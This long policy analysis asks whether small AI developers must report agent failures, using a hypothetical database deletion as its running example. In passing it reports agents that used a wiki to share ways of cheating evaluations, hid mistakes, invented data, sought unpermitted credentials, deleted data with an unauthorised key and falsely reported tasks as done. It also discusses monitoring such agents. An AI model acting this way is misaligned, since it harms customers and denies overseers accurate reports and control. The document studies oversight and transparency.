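If the startup's founders keep quiet, an engineer who reports the problem has no protection under the California and Illinois acts. Both acts forbid frontier developers to punish employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act, but the startup is not a frontier developer. Even at a frontier developer, the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

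California's general employment law already protected employees at firms of any size who reported what they reasonably believed to be a violation of the law, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place. It could cover an engineer who revealed that a startup had illegally withheld notice of a data breach, but probably not one who revealed a near miss, because staying silent about a near miss is usually legal. In a company of 12 people, the founders could also easily guess who had spoken.

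### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the largest and most capable kind. It requires their providers to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning by a startup uses far less.

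Article 73 matters more to small developers. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), it applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and its wording has no exception for small firms. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, as well as AI safety components in certain regulated products. A startup whose agent screens job applicants is therefore covered, but one that sells a coding agent normally is not. The provider must report an incident to a national authority, generally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

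The provider must report a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out from the Act. A malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is lower than the American one, since a single injury can be enough. But DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined. If the startup sold a hiring agent that deleted 3,000 job applications, the loss might be serious harm to property, a breach of data protection rules that protect a fundamental right, or neither. A small firm would probably have to pay a lawyer to find out.

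The Commission's draft guidance makes the first step easier to meet. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that an incident or malfunction may include unexpected behaviour, downtime or a sharp drop in accuracy. Near misses still don't count, because the malfunction must lead to one of the listed harms. Damage that builds up gradually may not count either. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* argues that the draft assumes a single system failing once, when some serious harm comes from many events or from several systems interacting. If 200 customers each lost half a day's work because of an agent, no single failure would be serious enough to report.

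Small firms must still report serious incidents, but the Act gives them some relief. It offers them simpler technical documentation and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under a regulator's supervision. It also lowers the maximum fine they face. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* puts the maximum for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum at whichever is lower. A startup with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000 instead of €15 million.

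None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So far, the only test of the Act's reporting rules involves a large company. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is again unclear whether OpenAI had to report, since the breach arguably caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's non-binding guidance, however, counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

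The investigation could affect how small firms think about reporting. Under the Commission's reporting template, as act legal explains, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the first prominent company to report came under investigation. Some founders could conclude that reporting attracts attention they would avoid by staying silent, while others could conclude that the company's mistake was filing an incomplete report.

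### The federal demand for reports

Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an agent escapes its limits. The White House has tried to make up for this with political pressure. In October 2026, its new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. The task force's leaders told "all SI companies" that they would not tolerate delayed notification or a failure to take responsibility (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

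This demand has little visible legal basis. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that month. It was building on an accord between the White House and AI executives that President Trump called "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The government could still pressure a company in other ways, for example through federal contracts.

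It is also unclear whether the demand applies to small developers. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and the companies that signed the accord include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. A startup with 12 employees and a rented model would have little reason to think the message was meant for it. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing a reporting system that is likewise for "labs" and is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

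The day after that meeting, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a more precise federal document. It sets out voluntary steps for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. Its central term is "control incident". According to Hoefer, an agent causes one when it takes significant actions that nobody instructed, in a way that defeats the controls its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event can count even if it harms no outsiders, but it does not count if an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause. The document also defines a control near miss and gives developers a way to report both kinds of event to the three agencies.

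This definition suits agent failures far better than the one in the state laws, but whether it covers the deleted database depends on the startup's precautions. If the system prompt had told the agent never to touch production data, the deletion would have broken a control. If the agent found a powerful key and had no instruction against using it, there was arguably no control to break, so a startup with fewer precautions has less to report. The practices are also voluntary and cover training and evaluation, whereas the agent deleted the database while working for a customer.

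In November the administration reportedly moved from threats to incentives. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Force advised federal agencies to limit, for at least 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents. Officials thought existing standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information. Emergent sells an AI app builder, and its article dates the meeting to both Saturday 14 November and a Thursday, so the details are uncertain.

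Even as Emergent describes it, the relief would do little for a small developer. Each agency would decide whether to follow the advice, and the advice would not bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing. Hoefer warns that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The relief also would not stop customers from leaving once they heard of the failure. The developer would also need to know whether its protection would continue after the 12 months ended.

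Congress is considering stronger measures, though again for the largest models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a federal regulator for advanced AI without overriding stronger state laws. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This could matter to a startup that rents its model, because the model provider might then bear part of the cost of a failure.

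### Laws that apply to firms of any size

Older laws apply based on what a company does, so the startup is not exempt because it is small. The most important here is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which counts the accidental destruction or loss of personal data as a breach, even if nobody stole or read it. The deleted database held names, addresses and orders, so its loss was a breach if the GDPR covers the customer.

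The GDPR divides the duty to report a breach between the two companies. The customer is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data, and the startup is normally a processor because it handles the data on the customer's behalf. The startup must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. The customer must tell its national data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The customer must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. If a backup restored everything within an hour, the customer might not have to tell anyone. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches. A future report under the AI Act would not replace the GDPR notice, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73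 serious incident reporting deployer guide* explains.

When a controller reports a breach under the GDPR, it must describe the breach, the likely consequences, and its response, but it does not have to say whether an AI system was involved or why that system acted as it did. The authority could therefore receive a complete and truthful notice without learning that a coding agent had mistaken a production database for a test copy.

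American data breach laws would usually not apply to the deletion. Every state has such a law, and these laws generally require notice when an unauthorised person obtains sensitive details, such as a name together with a social security number. In this case nobody obtained anything, and names, addresses and orders are often not sensitive enough to count. The laws could have applied if the agent had posted customers' social security numbers on a public website.

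The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could apply if customers install the agent as software on their own machines. Since September 2026, it has required makers of software products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of a severe incident affecting the product's security, though small firms cannot be fined for missing that first deadline. The Act defines a severe incident in terms of the product's ability to protect important data, and it is debatable whether an agent destroying data by mistake would count.

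Product liability law affects what a firm gains by hiding evidence, though it does not require a report. A new EU directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, and lost data counts only if its owner did not use it for professional purposes. Someone could therefore claim if a defective agent deleted their family photographs, but a business could not claim for the loss of its production database.

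Under the same directive, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence and can presume the product was defective if the maker refuses. Withholding a log is therefore risky, but the duty covers only evidence the maker has. A startup that never kept logs has nothing to hand over, so the directive does not remove the incentive to record less.

Two other kinds of law can apply indirectly. EU rules require banks to report major technology incidents to their supervisors, so if the customer is a bank, it will need the facts from the startup. American consumer protection law forbids companies of any size from making deceptive claims. The startup may be free to say nothing about the deletion, but it would take a serious risk if it kept claiming on its website that the agent had never damaged a customer's data.

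Applied to the deleted database, these rules give the following results.

| Rule | Does it bind the startup? | Does the deletion trigger it? | Who must hear, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws (California, New York, Illinois) | No, it has trained no frontier model | No, the loss is far below $1 billion | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No, it provides no model with systemic risk | Probably not | Nobody |
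| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, a coding agent is not normally high-risk, and the duties start in December 2027 | Possibly, if the agent were high-risk | Nobody |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Unclear, and probably not enforceable | Unclear | The federal government, immediately |
| Federal practices for control incidents | No, they are voluntary | No, they cover training and evaluation | Nobody |
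| GDPR | Yes, if it handles data for a customer that the GDPR covers | Yes | The customer, without undue delay; the customer then has 72 hours to tell the authority unless risk is unlikely |
| US state breach laws | Yes | Usually not, since nobody obtained the data | Usually nobody |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, if it sells installable software in the EU | Debatable | A national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours |
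| EU product liability directive | Yes, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | No, the data was for business use | Nobody, but a court can order evidence in other cases |
| Rules for banks | Indirectly, through the customer | Only if the customer is a bank and the incident is major | The customer's supervisor |

None of these rules would require the startup to publish an account of what happened. If the key had been read-only and the delete command had failed, the incident would have been a near miss, and hardly any of the rules would apply. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

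### Whether to exempt small developers

California's legislators deliberately exempted small developers. SB 53's stated aim is to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This concern has some merit, because the fixed costs of reporting burden small firms most. Heavier duties could also discourage useful work. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI.

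A computing threshold is also easy to apply, because a developer can usually work out before training whether it will use more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify. A law covering "agents" would be harder to apply, because the term has no settled definition.

Matias and Zhang argue that the harm an agent can do depends on how independently it acts, where it works and which tools it can use, and they would base the law on those criteria instead of a computing threshold. They point out that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. When such an agent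 runs on an open-weight model, the model's developer cannot see what goes wrong, so they want reporting to cover everyone from the model's developer to the organisation that deploys the agent.

They also answer part of the cost argument. They say the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that the state laws require so little information that they could cover many more kinds of event without becoming a heavy burden. Their argument is about frontier developers, but a report of a few lines would not cost a startup much either. The cost would rise if regulators also demanded the details Arnold and Llerena want, such as how the developer detected the failure and what safeguards were in place.

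The definition of an incident matters as much as which companies the law covers, though both sides tend to focus on coverage. If New York extended its act to every company that builds agents, the startup would still not have to report the deleted database, because it is not a critical safety incident. Lowering the threshold for harm while keeping the computing threshold would only bring more reports from the same few laboratories. To receive reports of deleted databases from startups, a state would have to change both, and then find a way to handle reports about a very large number of agents. Using Matias and Zhang's criteria, it could begin with agents that can change or delete data in other people's systems.

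California is unlikely to make either change soon. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says the state still has to settle which companies to cover as it implements SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. But SB 53 requires it to keep those definitions focused on the frontier, and the required review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and said that further legislation might be needed then.

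## Voluntary reporting schemes and whom they protect

The law seldom requires small developers to report agent failures, so most reports would have to reach outsiders through voluntary schemes. Four have appeared since March 2025. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the only one that openly invites small developers, and it is still a draft. None can stop a customer from suing over what a report reveals.

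| | SAFE | Frontier Model Forum exchange | OpenAI's framework | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a small developer use it? | Yes, if it opens | No | No, but it could copy it | Yes, though larger developers are the main audience |
| What does the reporter submit? | A confidential report, then a public one where appropriate | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Accounts of OpenAI's own models | Notices of incidents and near misses |
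| Who sees it? | The exchange, affected organisations and sometimes the public | Six member companies | The public | Affected parties, three agencies and the public |
| What protects the reporter? | Confidentiality at first, but no safe harbour | Limits on how members use the information | A right for staff to appeal to senior leaders | Nothing that would bind a court |
| Has anyone used it? | Apparently not | Yes | Yes, for six reports at its launch | No public count |

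### SAFE

The Linux Foundation published the SAFE draft for comment on 4 August 2026. The Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members wrote it, had formed a week earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting and modelled it on NASA's confidential reporting scheme for aviation.

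Axios reports that the draft calls on AI developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, and independent researchers to take part, so the 12-person startup, its customer and a university group could all join. Government agencies could attend as observers with no control over the exchange, but a cautious founder would want to know how much the observers can read.

Members would agree to report an agent that enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. Members would have to report an incident even if the agent mistook a real system for a simulation, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

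The deleted database is a borderline case. The agent used a powerful key that nobody had told it to use, which might count as unauthorised access to the customer's system. But the customer's own engineer had set the agent to work there, and no data leaked. If the customer had given the agent the key, the list would probably not cover the deletion, although the loss would be just as large. It would probably not cover an agent that falsely reports a task as done either. The list suits break-ins better than mistakes, perhaps because security companies helped to write it. SiliconANGLE describes the channel as open to agent misbehaviour more generally, so the startup might be able to submit the deletion even if it didn't have to.

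A member's deadlines would be:

- **Affected organisations:** as soon as possible.
- **Customers:** within 72 hours of a credible exposure of data.
- **The exchange:** an initial confidential report within four business days.
- **The public:** a preliminary factual report within 30 days.
- **Follow-up:** an update on repairs within 90 days.

Cybersecurity Dive notes that the 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". This exception matters to a startup because a confidential report would not drive away customers, but a public one a month later could if it named the startup. A lawyer could probably find a constraint that justified publishing nothing, and other startups would then have to rely on whatever general guidance the exchange produced.

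Members would also have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the harness (another word for scaffolding) to an aircraft's flight recorder. Keeping these records is easier for a startup than sharing them, since they may contain customer data that the startup may have promised to keep private. SAFE would respect existing contracts, so the startup might need the customer's permission to share its best evidence.

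The draft offers no formal safe harbour. Its organisers expect companies to take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback".

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because threat information mostly describes what an attacker did, whereas a report to SAFE would describe what the company's own product did and when its engineers found out. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members can afford a lawsuit much more easily than a startup can, warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or a loss of competitive position. Companies that welcomed a draft in August also hadn't yet had to report anything embarrassing under it.

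When the draft came out, the scheme had no launch date and no way to file a report, and it seems not to have launched by early December. Cybersecurity Dive also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance. A startup's report might therefore warn other agent developers without reaching the company that could fix the underlying model.

SAFE could still help small developers that never report anything. The Linux Foundation envisions a shared catalogue of tests, detection rules and reference configurations, which would be most useful to a team with no security staff. For example, it might include a rule that stops an agent from deleting a production database without human approval. But if anyone can download the catalogue, developers can still free-ride on others' reports.

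### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Frontier Model Forum's information exchange is already operating, but small developers cannot join it. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that the exchange's six members agreed in March 2025 to share: weaknesses in frontier models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate the models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including the ability to act autonomously.

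Forum members may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. The Forum also built legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. These terms address one fear that keeps companies quiet, that a competitor will exploit what it learns. They don't protect companies from courts or regulators, which are not parties to the agreement.

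The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but its brief gives neither the number of reports nor an example of an improvement, so outsiders cannot verify this from it.

Small developers are outside the exchange partly because the Forum deliberately keeps its scope narrow. It wants to connect the teams that work on the most serious risks, and warns that a vague mandate would burden them with information of little use. A team working on biological weapons risks could easily see a startup's account of one lost database that way. The Forum plans to admit other frontier AI companies and to distribute safety tools more widely, so small developers may eventually get some of the tools without joining the exchange.

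Small developers can take part only through their model provider. Suppose a startup discovers that the model it rents tends to mistake production databases for test copies. That could count as a weakness in a frontier model, and if the provider is a member, it could report the weakness to the other five members. The startup would have no say in that decision. Other startups using the same model would probably benefit only if the provider fixed the weakness or chose to warn its customers.

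### OpenAI's framework and the wiki incident

OpenAI adopted a public reporting framework after outsiders exposed a failure it had not disclosed. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers that had about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

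OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board for about two months to exchange advice on evaluation tasks, including how to cheat. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The posts stopped abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the site, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It acknowledged the incident on 5 September, said the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases, and promised a framework.

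The researchers could reconstruct the episode because a wiki keeps a public history of its edits. An agent that fails inside a customer's private systems leaves no public record, so outsiders are much less likely to expose a startup.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, where misalignment means that a model's goals or actions depart from what people intended. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how to handle it. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

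Outsiders may therefore wait longest to read about the failures that affected them, though OpenAI can issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. The deadlines also seem to start only after reviewers have sorted a case. The earliest event in the first six reports happened in October 2025, 11 months before publication.

Those reports describe models that hid mistakes, invented data, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, put files on the public internet, or communicated between training environments that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that all six cases arose while the models were in development. Forlini (2026) writes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that none seemed as serious as the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was thus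 publishing the kind of minor failure that developers can most easily keep quiet, and it says it will favour openness even when unsure how much a case matters.

Critics mostly object that OpenAI can stop reporting whenever it likes. Forlini notes that a voluntary framework lets the company conceal particular cases. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that legislators should expand the American transparency laws so that the public hears about the next incident, whichever company causes it. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the wiki incident, but the EU code of practice it signed sets no deadline for reporting an event of this kind, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

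Outsiders also cannot easily check what OpenAI leaves out. After the Hugging Face breach, the company invited three researchers from two non-profits to investigate, but it set the terms and gave them only a few days on site. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company for access and want to stay on good terms with it. A startup that copied the framework would probably have no outside investigators.

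### What it would cost a small team to copy OpenAI

A startup cannot file reports under OpenAI's framework, which covers only OpenAI's models, but it could adopt the same procedure in an afternoon. It would need a short written policy, someone to review suspected failures, a deadline and a standard page for publishing them. The right of appeal would work less well, because in a company of 12 people, the founder who fears losing a customer may be both the reviewer and the senior leader who hears the appeal. An outside adviser could hear appeals instead, if the startup trusted one with its customers' information.

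A public promise also carries some legal risk. If the startup advertised that it disclosed every failure within six business days and then withheld one, a regulator could treat the promise as a deceptive claim. A modest promise, such as telling affected customers within three days, would be easier to keep.

Finding the failures costs more than writing them up. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes how OpenAI uses one of its own models to watch its internal coding agents. A startup could pay a provider for a model to do the same job. If its agent completed 50,000 runs a month and each run left a record of 20,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge), checking every record would mean processing a billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $1,000 a month.

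The larger burden is the time people spend reviewing the results. If the monitor flagged one run in 200, an engineer would have 250 flags a month to review, which would take about 42 hours at ten minutes each. The startup could reduce this by checking only runs where the agent deleted something or used a powerful key. It would then find most of the dangerous near misses but overlook many tasks the agent falsely reported as done.

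Some of this monitoring may come with the rented model. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a check on whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions correctly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The check can stop a conversation, but it runs separately from the agent's work, so it may act too late to save a database that takes nine seconds to delete. OpenAI warns that the check can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and still advises developers to require human approval for consequential actions. The flags would give a small team an easy source of possible near misses, though someone would still have to investigate them.

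A university group may run far fewer tasks than a startup, so its researchers could read many of the records themselves, but the student who understood the logs may leave before anyone asks about them. The group could require a one-page note on unexpected behaviour at the end of every experiment, which would take fewer resources than an automated monitor.

### The federal practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains the most practical advice for a small team, although the three federal agencies wrote it with larger developers in mind. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in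 which developers test models.

The document is intended for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, regardless of how much computing power they have bought. A university group that has never trained a model could qualify by testing an agent built on a rented model. The practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, and the definition of a control incident includes events during an agent's use.

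The definition also covers breaches of implicit policies, so the deletion might count even if the startup never told its agent to leave production data alone. Most people would say that a request to fix a test implies that the agent shouldn't delete the customer's business records.

Several of the preparatory practices require few resources. A small team can give an agent only the access its task needs, tell it clearly where the task ends, restrict it to approved network addresses, and build a way to stop it quickly. In the running example, limiting the agent to the access its task needed would have turned the incident into a near miss. The agencies also ask organisations to open a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents. For a startup, this could be an email address that someone checks every day. Large companies can need one too. Wheatley reports that OpenAI learned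 of the Hugging Face breach only when Hugging Face told it several weeks later.

Other practices assume more staff than a startup has. The agencies recommend drills, severity scores, independent auditors and tests in which people try to defeat the controls. According to Hoefer, they also want organisations to respond to an incident by reconstructing what the agent did from tamper-evident logs, finding the root cause, writing an after-action report and strengthening the controls before restarting the agent. A startup whose only product is the agent would lose sales every day the agent was off. It might do better to restart the agent with read-only access while investigating.

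The last stage is to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Reports to the government go to the three agencies, none of which is mainly a regulator, which may reassure a founder who fears a fine. But neither the voluntary guidance nor the federal liability relief reportedly proposed in November would stop a customer from suing. The guidance also gives victims no right to be told anything. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves them dangerously exposed.

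The agencies are still working out who should do what. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of a May meeting that drew more than 400 participants. It lists future work, including new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, better information sharing, and clearer responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users. A startup that builds an agent on someone else's model doesn't fit neatly into any of those three groups. After a deletion, the startup, its provider and its customer could each reasonably expect one of the others to report it.

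## What agent developers publish, by count

The voluntary schemes have received few reports so far, so the main evidence on what agent developers disclose comes from outsiders who count public documents and collect accounts of failures. The most detailed count shows that most developers publish little about their agents' safety, but it covers mainly large companies and well-known startups, and hardly any small developers.

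### How researchers compiled the AI Agent Index

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues first published in February 2026, describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers used AI models to find 95 candidates, then kept those that handled general tasks and needed no programming skill. Each agent also had to meet at least one test of prominence: 10,000 searches (or 20,000 GitHub stars), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer in a recognised group such as the Frontier Model Forum.

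These rules favour large or well-known developers. The candidates left out include SWE-agent, built by university researchers, and Aider, an open-source coding tool. Cursor, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, is also missing, probably because the index excludes agents that only write code.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in all. They used only public material, such as documentation, websites and demonstrations, and did not test the agents. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent, which kept the judgements consistent, and a second researcher checked every entry. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" when they had confirmed that something did not exist.

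On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent the developers their draft entries and gave them until 11 January to point out errors or missed documents. Only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. This period included the Christmas holidays, and some requests may never have reached the right person.

More developers replied for the first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025). Staufer and colleagues say this is because it included academic research groups, which often responded. Research groups may be more willing than companies to discuss their agents, although checking a description of an agent is much easier than reporting that the agent failed.

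### What the developers published

The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%. Only four agents had their own system card, a document that describes how a system behaves and what tests its developer ran. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from the three largest American laboratories. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no internal safety test results, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents.

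Some of the other agents run on models that have system cards, but those cards do not cover what the agent's builder adds. In the running example, testing the model alone would probably not have revealed the danger of a powerful key in the customer's files.

The blanks are spread unevenly over the eight safety fields:

| Safety field | Agents marked "None found" (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Ways for outsiders to report flaws, including paid rewards | 8 |
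| Guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 15 |
| Sandboxing (running the agent in a closed environment) | 17 |
| Types of risk evaluated | 19 |
| Internal safety evaluations | 21 |
| Third-party testing | 22 |
| Known incidents or reported flaws | 22 |

The table leaves out entries where the researchers confirmed that nothing existed, which is probably why two of its figures are lower than the 25 and 23 above. Its rows also add up to 133, two fewer than the paper's total.

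Developers were most likely to explain how outsiders could report a flaw to them. Staufer and colleagues found flaw-reporting programmes for 18 agents, but known incidents or flaws for only eight. Developers receive information through these programmes and can then decide whether to publish it.

The count of completed fields overstates how much a customer could learn from them, because the average completed field is only 14 words long. HubSpot, for example, names the firm that tried to break into its product but gives neither the method nor the results.

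Seven of the eight fields also concern precautions and tests rather than failures. A developer could complete all seven without disclosing a failure, and a startup that published every failure could still leave them blank. The 56% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many failures developers withhold.

### Too few small developers to compare

The AI Agent Index contains too few small developers to show whether they publish less than large ones. Its website lists 30 agents from 22 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built ten of the agents, and most of the others come from large companies such as Microsoft, SAP and Alibaba or from well-known startups such as Perplexity and Glean. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller developers may behave differently.

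Browser Use, a startup whose agent operates a web browser, is probably the closest to a small developer in the AI Agent Index. It most likely qualified because its code is popular on GitHub, so it is better known than most startups. Its entry has six blanks among the eight safety fields, compared with an average of 4.5. But Moonshot AI and Manus, which had raised far more money, have seven blanks each. One startup is too few to compare small developers with larger ones.

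Staufer and colleagues found the most consistent safety reporting at four large companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. But size alone doesn't seem to make a company open. Agents for business use had blanks in 66% of their safety fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Several makers of business agents, such as IBM, SAP and Salesforce, could easily afford to write a safety report, so the fixed costs that may deter a startup are unlikely to explain all of these blanks.

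These companies may give safety information to their customers privately, which a search of public documents would miss. They may also publish what they expect buyers to look for. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents documented compliance with at least one recognised standard. Browser Use, for instance, reports complying with SOC 2, a standard for protecting customers' data. An auditor can confirm that a startup handles data carefully without checking whether its agent would delete a database.

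The first edition would be better for comparing developers by size. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page for that edition, it covered 67 systems, which the researchers found partly through academic papers and benchmark rankings. They published the raw data, so readers could sort the systems by developer size. That edition also found limited information on how developers manage risk, but it describes agents as of the end of 2024, before many of today's agents existed.

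### Who revealed the known incidents

The eight agents with known incidents or flaws are Claude Code, Gemini Enterprise, Manus, Microsoft Copilot Studio, ChatGPT, Opera Neon, Perplexity Comet and ServiceNow's agents. Staufer and colleagues write that security researchers or affected parties had already made these cases public. The AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon* entry, for example, lists a vulnerability to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. The report came through Bugcrowd, a platform that outside researchers use to tell companies about flaws.

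The entry for Claude Code is an exception because it links to Anthropic's own announcement. In that case, people used the agent for spying, so it was doing what its users wanted. The paper gives no example of a developer disclosing a damaging mistake by its agent that nobody outside the company had noticed.

Famous products also attract more scrutiny. A researcher who finds a flaw in ChatGPT can expect attention and perhaps a reward, but few researchers will examine an agent with 40 business customers. The incident field for Browser Use could be blank partly because few people have looked for problems.

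In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported known incidents or concerns for five agents. The later version of the index lists eight. Both versions describe the agents as of the end of 2025, so the researchers must have either found more cases from before that date or changed what they counted.

### How failures enter the AI Incident Database

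The AI Incident Database collects accounts of harm from AI systems, including agents. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide whether to include it. Ezell and colleagues noted that the database relies on news articles. Someone usually has to notice a failure and speak about it publicly, and a journalist has to consider it worth covering, before it appears there. The PocketOS deletion became news because the founder of the affected company described it.

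Journalists are less likely to report a failure at an unknown startup, because they may see no story in a lost database at a company readers have never heard of.

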